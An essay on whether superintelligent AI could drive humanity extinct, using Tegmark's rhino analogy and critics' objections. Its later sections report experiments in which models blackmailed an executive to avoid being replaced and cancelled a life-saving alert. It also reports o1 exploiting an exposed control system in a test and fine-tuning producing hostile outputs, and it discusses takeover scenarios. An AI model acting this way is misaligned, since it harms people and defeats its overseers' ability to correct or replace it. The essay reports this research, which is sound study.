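*Life 3.0* opens with a story about a small team whose AI specialises in programming AI systems. The AI redesigns its own software four times in five hours and becomes superhuman at that task. Within three days it can make world-class animated films to earn money, and over the following months it takes over the world while no other team comes close. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this scenario in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. He wrote that technology has mostly improved gradually and that leading teams have usually been only modestly ahead of the rest. He found little in the book to show that AI would be different, apart from Tegmark's suspicion that there is a simple, undiscovered design for a better-than-human mind.

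The race between AI companies has so far gone more as Hanson expected. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the best freely downloadable Chinese models are only some months behind. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun finds this pattern reassuring. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning from podcast interviews about AI risk. It identified as one of LeCun's premises that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single actor gains a lasting decisive lead.

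But premise (3) compares AI with humans, not with other AI. The western black rhino died out without any one person surpassing all others, and the poachers competed with each other. Several rival AIs could surpass humanity by as much as a single AI could. Their rivalry would help us if some of them protected people, as rangers protected other rhinos. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect a lasting balance of power between several AIs to go badly for humans too.

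In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes the more basic objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in an interview why superintelligence would be deadly but not how anyone would build it. Newport compares this to lecturing bioethicists on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus before showing that anyone can clone one. Yudkowsky has warned about AI for decades and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Newport also rejects I. J. Good's argument, which Tegmark uses, that a smart enough machine would design a smarter one. In Newport's view, nobody knew how to make current systems capable of building cutting-edge systems on their own, and the best coding models struggled to produce much more than basic demos.

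A safety researcher replied in the comments that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and founders of the field were warning that it might kill everyone, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. He doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence. But he argued that human brains work by some set of algorithms, and that running those algorithms faster and at a larger scale would be enough to produce it.

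Newport's description of coding models is now out of date. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) recounts that Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research right after winning a Fields Medal, partly because he saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed.

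None of this is superintelligence, and the best agent still fails at most of those freelance projects. But AI already helps to build AI, so Good's argument is no longer based on a purely imaginary machine.

The gap in ability between AI and humans may not need to be as wide as the one between humans and rhinos, either. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers an AI that is vastly better than us at some things, such as engineering or speed, and worse at others. Such an AI could still cause a disaster. A poacher with a rifle and a way to find a rhino can kill it even though the rhino has a better sense of smell.

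### Rhinos did not design humans

Rhinos had no influence over what humans wanted, whereas engineers choose how to train an AI, which is a large difference in our favour. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also contrasts AI training with natural selection. Evolution could not aim human motives directly at spreading genes, because until recently humans had no concept of doing so. An AI will plausibly have concepts like honesty and harmlessness early in its training, so these concepts are more likely to shape what it wants.

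Tegmark replies that nobody yet knows how to use this advantage reliably, because getting a machine to learn, adopt and retain our goals is an unsolved problem. Some researchers hope to make AI "corrigible", meaning that it would not mind people switching it off and changing its goals to fix their mistakes. But a goal can stop making sense even if the AI keeps it. Tegmark imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It promotes compassion and church attendance until it learns enough about people to conclude that there are no souls.

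Conitzer sets the technical problem aside and asks what success would look like. He supposes that ants had somehow managed to align humans with their interests, and writes short memoirs by the humans who serve them:

- Some humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, as the ants would wish. They never develop science, so when a disease kills whole colonies they have no idea what to do.
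- Others get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this and cannot understand it afterwards.
- A third group studies disease but may only take actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop a fungicide.
- In the last memoir, a council works out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It concludes that some ants should travel in spaceships at close to the speed of light.

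Conitzer thinks no version is completely satisfactory, because the ants' concepts are too limited to guide beings with so many more options, and a council that ignores those concepts is imposing its own idea of what is good for ants. He acknowledges that humans created AI, whereas ants did not create humans, but considers this irrelevant because he is asking what alignment would achieve, not how it could come about.

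The memoirs give good reason to think that designing a superintelligence would not be enough to get what we want from it, but they are weaker evidence that it would drive us extinct. The anteater farmers leave the ants worse off than they would have been without humans, but the disease would presumably have struck anyway, and the ants with spaceships are still alive. Conitzer also concedes that existing alignment methods may suit AI that is not as far ahead of us.

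### Does AI need evolution to want things?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and LeCun argue that people wrongly attribute the drives of evolved animals to machines. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science excerpt from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker traces the fear of a robot takeover to confusing intelligence with a will to power. *The Selfish Machine* quotes LeCun's argument that AI systems never went through natural selection and so "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". If this is right, poachers and loggers, who compete for resources as evolved creatures do, are poor models for AI.

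Tegmark anticipated this objection. He describes a computer game in which a robot's only goal is to save as many sheep as possible from a wolf, a goal that has nothing to do with survival or wealth. But the robot can't save any more sheep if it runs into a bomb, so it has a reason to avoid being blown up. It also has a reason to explore, because there may be a shorter way to the pasture, and exploring may lead it to a potion that makes it run faster and a gun for shooting the wolf. The robot ends up protecting itself and collecting resources because doing so helps it save sheep. These are instrumental subgoals, which are worth pursuing because they help with many different final goals.

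Tegmark applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence whose only goal is to play the board game Go as well as possible. It would rebuild the Solar System into a giant computer without regard for the inhabitants. The reasoning does not apply to goals that an AI can achieve without continuing to run, such as destroying itself.

Critics accept that subgoals can arise this way but deny that they must. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control, so they need not develop any ambition to survive or dominate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) agrees with Tegmark that catastrophe does not require hostility, but says that whether resources and continued operation become useful to an AI depends on the system and its constraints.

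The sheep robot example supports them. Its goal is to save as many sheep as possible, it can go anywhere, and the game contains a gun. A robot that had to bring in ten sheep along a marked path and then switch off would have little use for a weapon. So the example refutes the claim that only evolution can produce a reason to survive, but it doesn't show that every AI would act on such a reason.

Yudkowsky answers in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that companies will not settle for modest machines. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into another computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A bug kept the target computer from starting, so the model scanned the network, found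 a control system the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the text.

The model persisted without any survival instinct, and companies have a commercial reason to train for such persistence. But it was still doing the task its testers had given it, and it harmed nobody. A machine that persists at a limited task would not necessarily take over the Solar System.

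### A model of an AI that has no use for us

Growiec and Prettner turned the concern about resources into an economic model, first published in 2025. They assume that an AI has taken over all important decisions and solves this problem:

$$\max_{C^{\dagger}} \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, u(C^{\dagger}(t))\, dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{K} = Y - C^{\dagger} - \delta K$$

Here *C*† is some good that humans do not need, such as paperclips. The first part adds up the value *u* that the AI gets from this good over all future time. The factor containing *ρ* gives less weight to later years. In the second part, the growth of *K*, the stock of machines and computers, equals everything the economy produces (*Y*) minus what goes into the good and what wears out (*δK*).

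In the model, the problem the AI solves doesn't include human consumption. Providing food and energy for people would use up resources without adding anything the AI values, so it provides none, and humanity dies as soon as the AI takes over. In another version, the AI values some of the things people need but not others, and it cuts the others as low as it can. These could be fresh water or, as in Tegmark's example, oxygen.

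The model shows how an AI's indifference could kill people, but it assumes three disputed points: that the AI already controls everything, gives no weight to people and can gain nothing from them. Growiec and Prettner do not claim to know how likely this is. They split the path to disaster into four uncertain steps: whether such an AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong, and whether initially good goals later fail and are not corrected. If each step has a 50% probability, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control is 19%. If the first stays at 50% and each of the others is 1%, the risk is about 0.01%.

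### Could we trade with it?

Humans might have something to offer a superintelligence. People who doubt this often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks ants could do plenty of useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes and repairing things in places we can't reach. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. She guesses that the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day. We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or promise them payment, but an AI would be able to talk to us.

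The rhino fits her argument even better than the ant. People wanted its horn, which grows back, so if it could have bargained, it might have offered poachers a regular supply in return for its life.

Grace concedes that AI may eventually do everything we do. Trade could survive even this, according to a well-known economic argument called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both and needs 26 hours on its own, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia specialises in buns and swaps some for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia's time falls to 25 hours and Sylvania's to 45.

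But this assumes that both countries continue to exist, whatever their workers earn. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but people sent many of them to glue factories because that work did not always pay for their hay. An AI could likewise gain more from the land and sunlight we use than from anything we could make with them. The horses in Tegmark's 2026 interview have the same problem, since they depend on people liking them once they are no longer useful.

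Grace's argument holds as long as AI still needs people or would lose a lot by fighting them. It could matter a great deal in the early years, when an agreement might prevent a conflict. The argument is much weaker for an AI that can replace human work cheaply and take what it wants without risk.

### Would caring a little be enough?

People have saved several kinds of rhino that they could have let die out. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"* summarises alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that AIs might be at least somewhat nice to us in the same way. An AI with the resources of a solar system or more could keep everyone alive using a tiny fraction of them, so even very weak concern for us might be enough.

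In Soares's restatement of the argument, humans are the only advanced minds we have seen, and they care at least a little about what other creatures want, so one might start with a 50% chance that another kind of mind would too. The odd details of human history might lower this to 10%, but not to 0.1%. A single example is weak evidence, but Tegmark's comparison relies on the same example. Someone who treats human behaviour towards rhinos as a guide to AI should consider conservationists as well as poachers.

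Yudkowsky answers that something being easy to do is no reason to do it. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars is about 77 dollars, and he will not give a stranger that sum merely because he can afford it. This refutes the argument that a superintelligence would leave us alone because space is big. It doesn't address the argument of Christiano, who expects the AI to care about us slightly. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* criticised Yudkowsky for leaving that argument out.

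In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page accompanying their book, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way. Otherwise it might grant every wish, including the first one for humanity's destruction, or preserve people after editing them to suit its tastes. They point out that even keen conservationists might remove agonising parasites from nature if they could. Christiano replied to Soares that most people who wanted to help a weaker species would notice if the species hated their plans, and would stop. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards Christiano's view, giving more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep humans alive but change them.

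Christiano is right that it is fairly easy to avoid murdering the creatures one is trying to help, but keeping their future open is harder. Many surviving rhinos live under guard in places people chose for them. Humans in that position would have escaped extinction but lost control of their future.

He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, but he does not think complete indifference accounts for most of that risk. Other possible causes include a war during the takeover, or several AIs that care a little about humans but fail to coordinate. Such a coordination failure is close to what happened to the western black rhino in Cameroon.

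### What experiments on AI models have found

In 2025, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether models would harm people in pursuit of an ordinary goal. For *Agentic Misalignment*, they put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model's goal was to promote American competitiveness. It then learned from emails that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

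Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not end it. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most models would cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him.

The researchers designed the scenarios to make harmful options stand out and harmless ones scarce, so these rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was being tested (6.5%). All these models are now several generations old. Still, the experiment is direct evidence for part of premise (4). The executive was an obstacle to the models' goal, and nobody had told them to hate him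 or to value their own survival.

Other research fits Tegmark's account less well. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The examples said nothing about humans or AI. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. In the team's follow-up, published in *Nature* in January 2026, some models gave misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

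Tegmark says the real risk is competence, not malice. These models were no more competent than before, yet they made openly hostile statements. That does not prove malice. Researchers at OpenAI traced the effect largely to internal patterns that correspond to a "toxic persona", and found that a few hundred harmless training examples restored normal behaviour. The models had probably slipped into a type of character learned from human writing. But if such a model controlled real tools, the harm to its victims would be the same even if it was only playing a part.

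Language models learn from human text, which contains a great deal of hatred of humans. AI does not need malice to be dangerous, but it could learn something that works like malice from that text. The rhino comparison has no counterpart to this, because people did not learn how to treat rhinos from anything rhinos had written.
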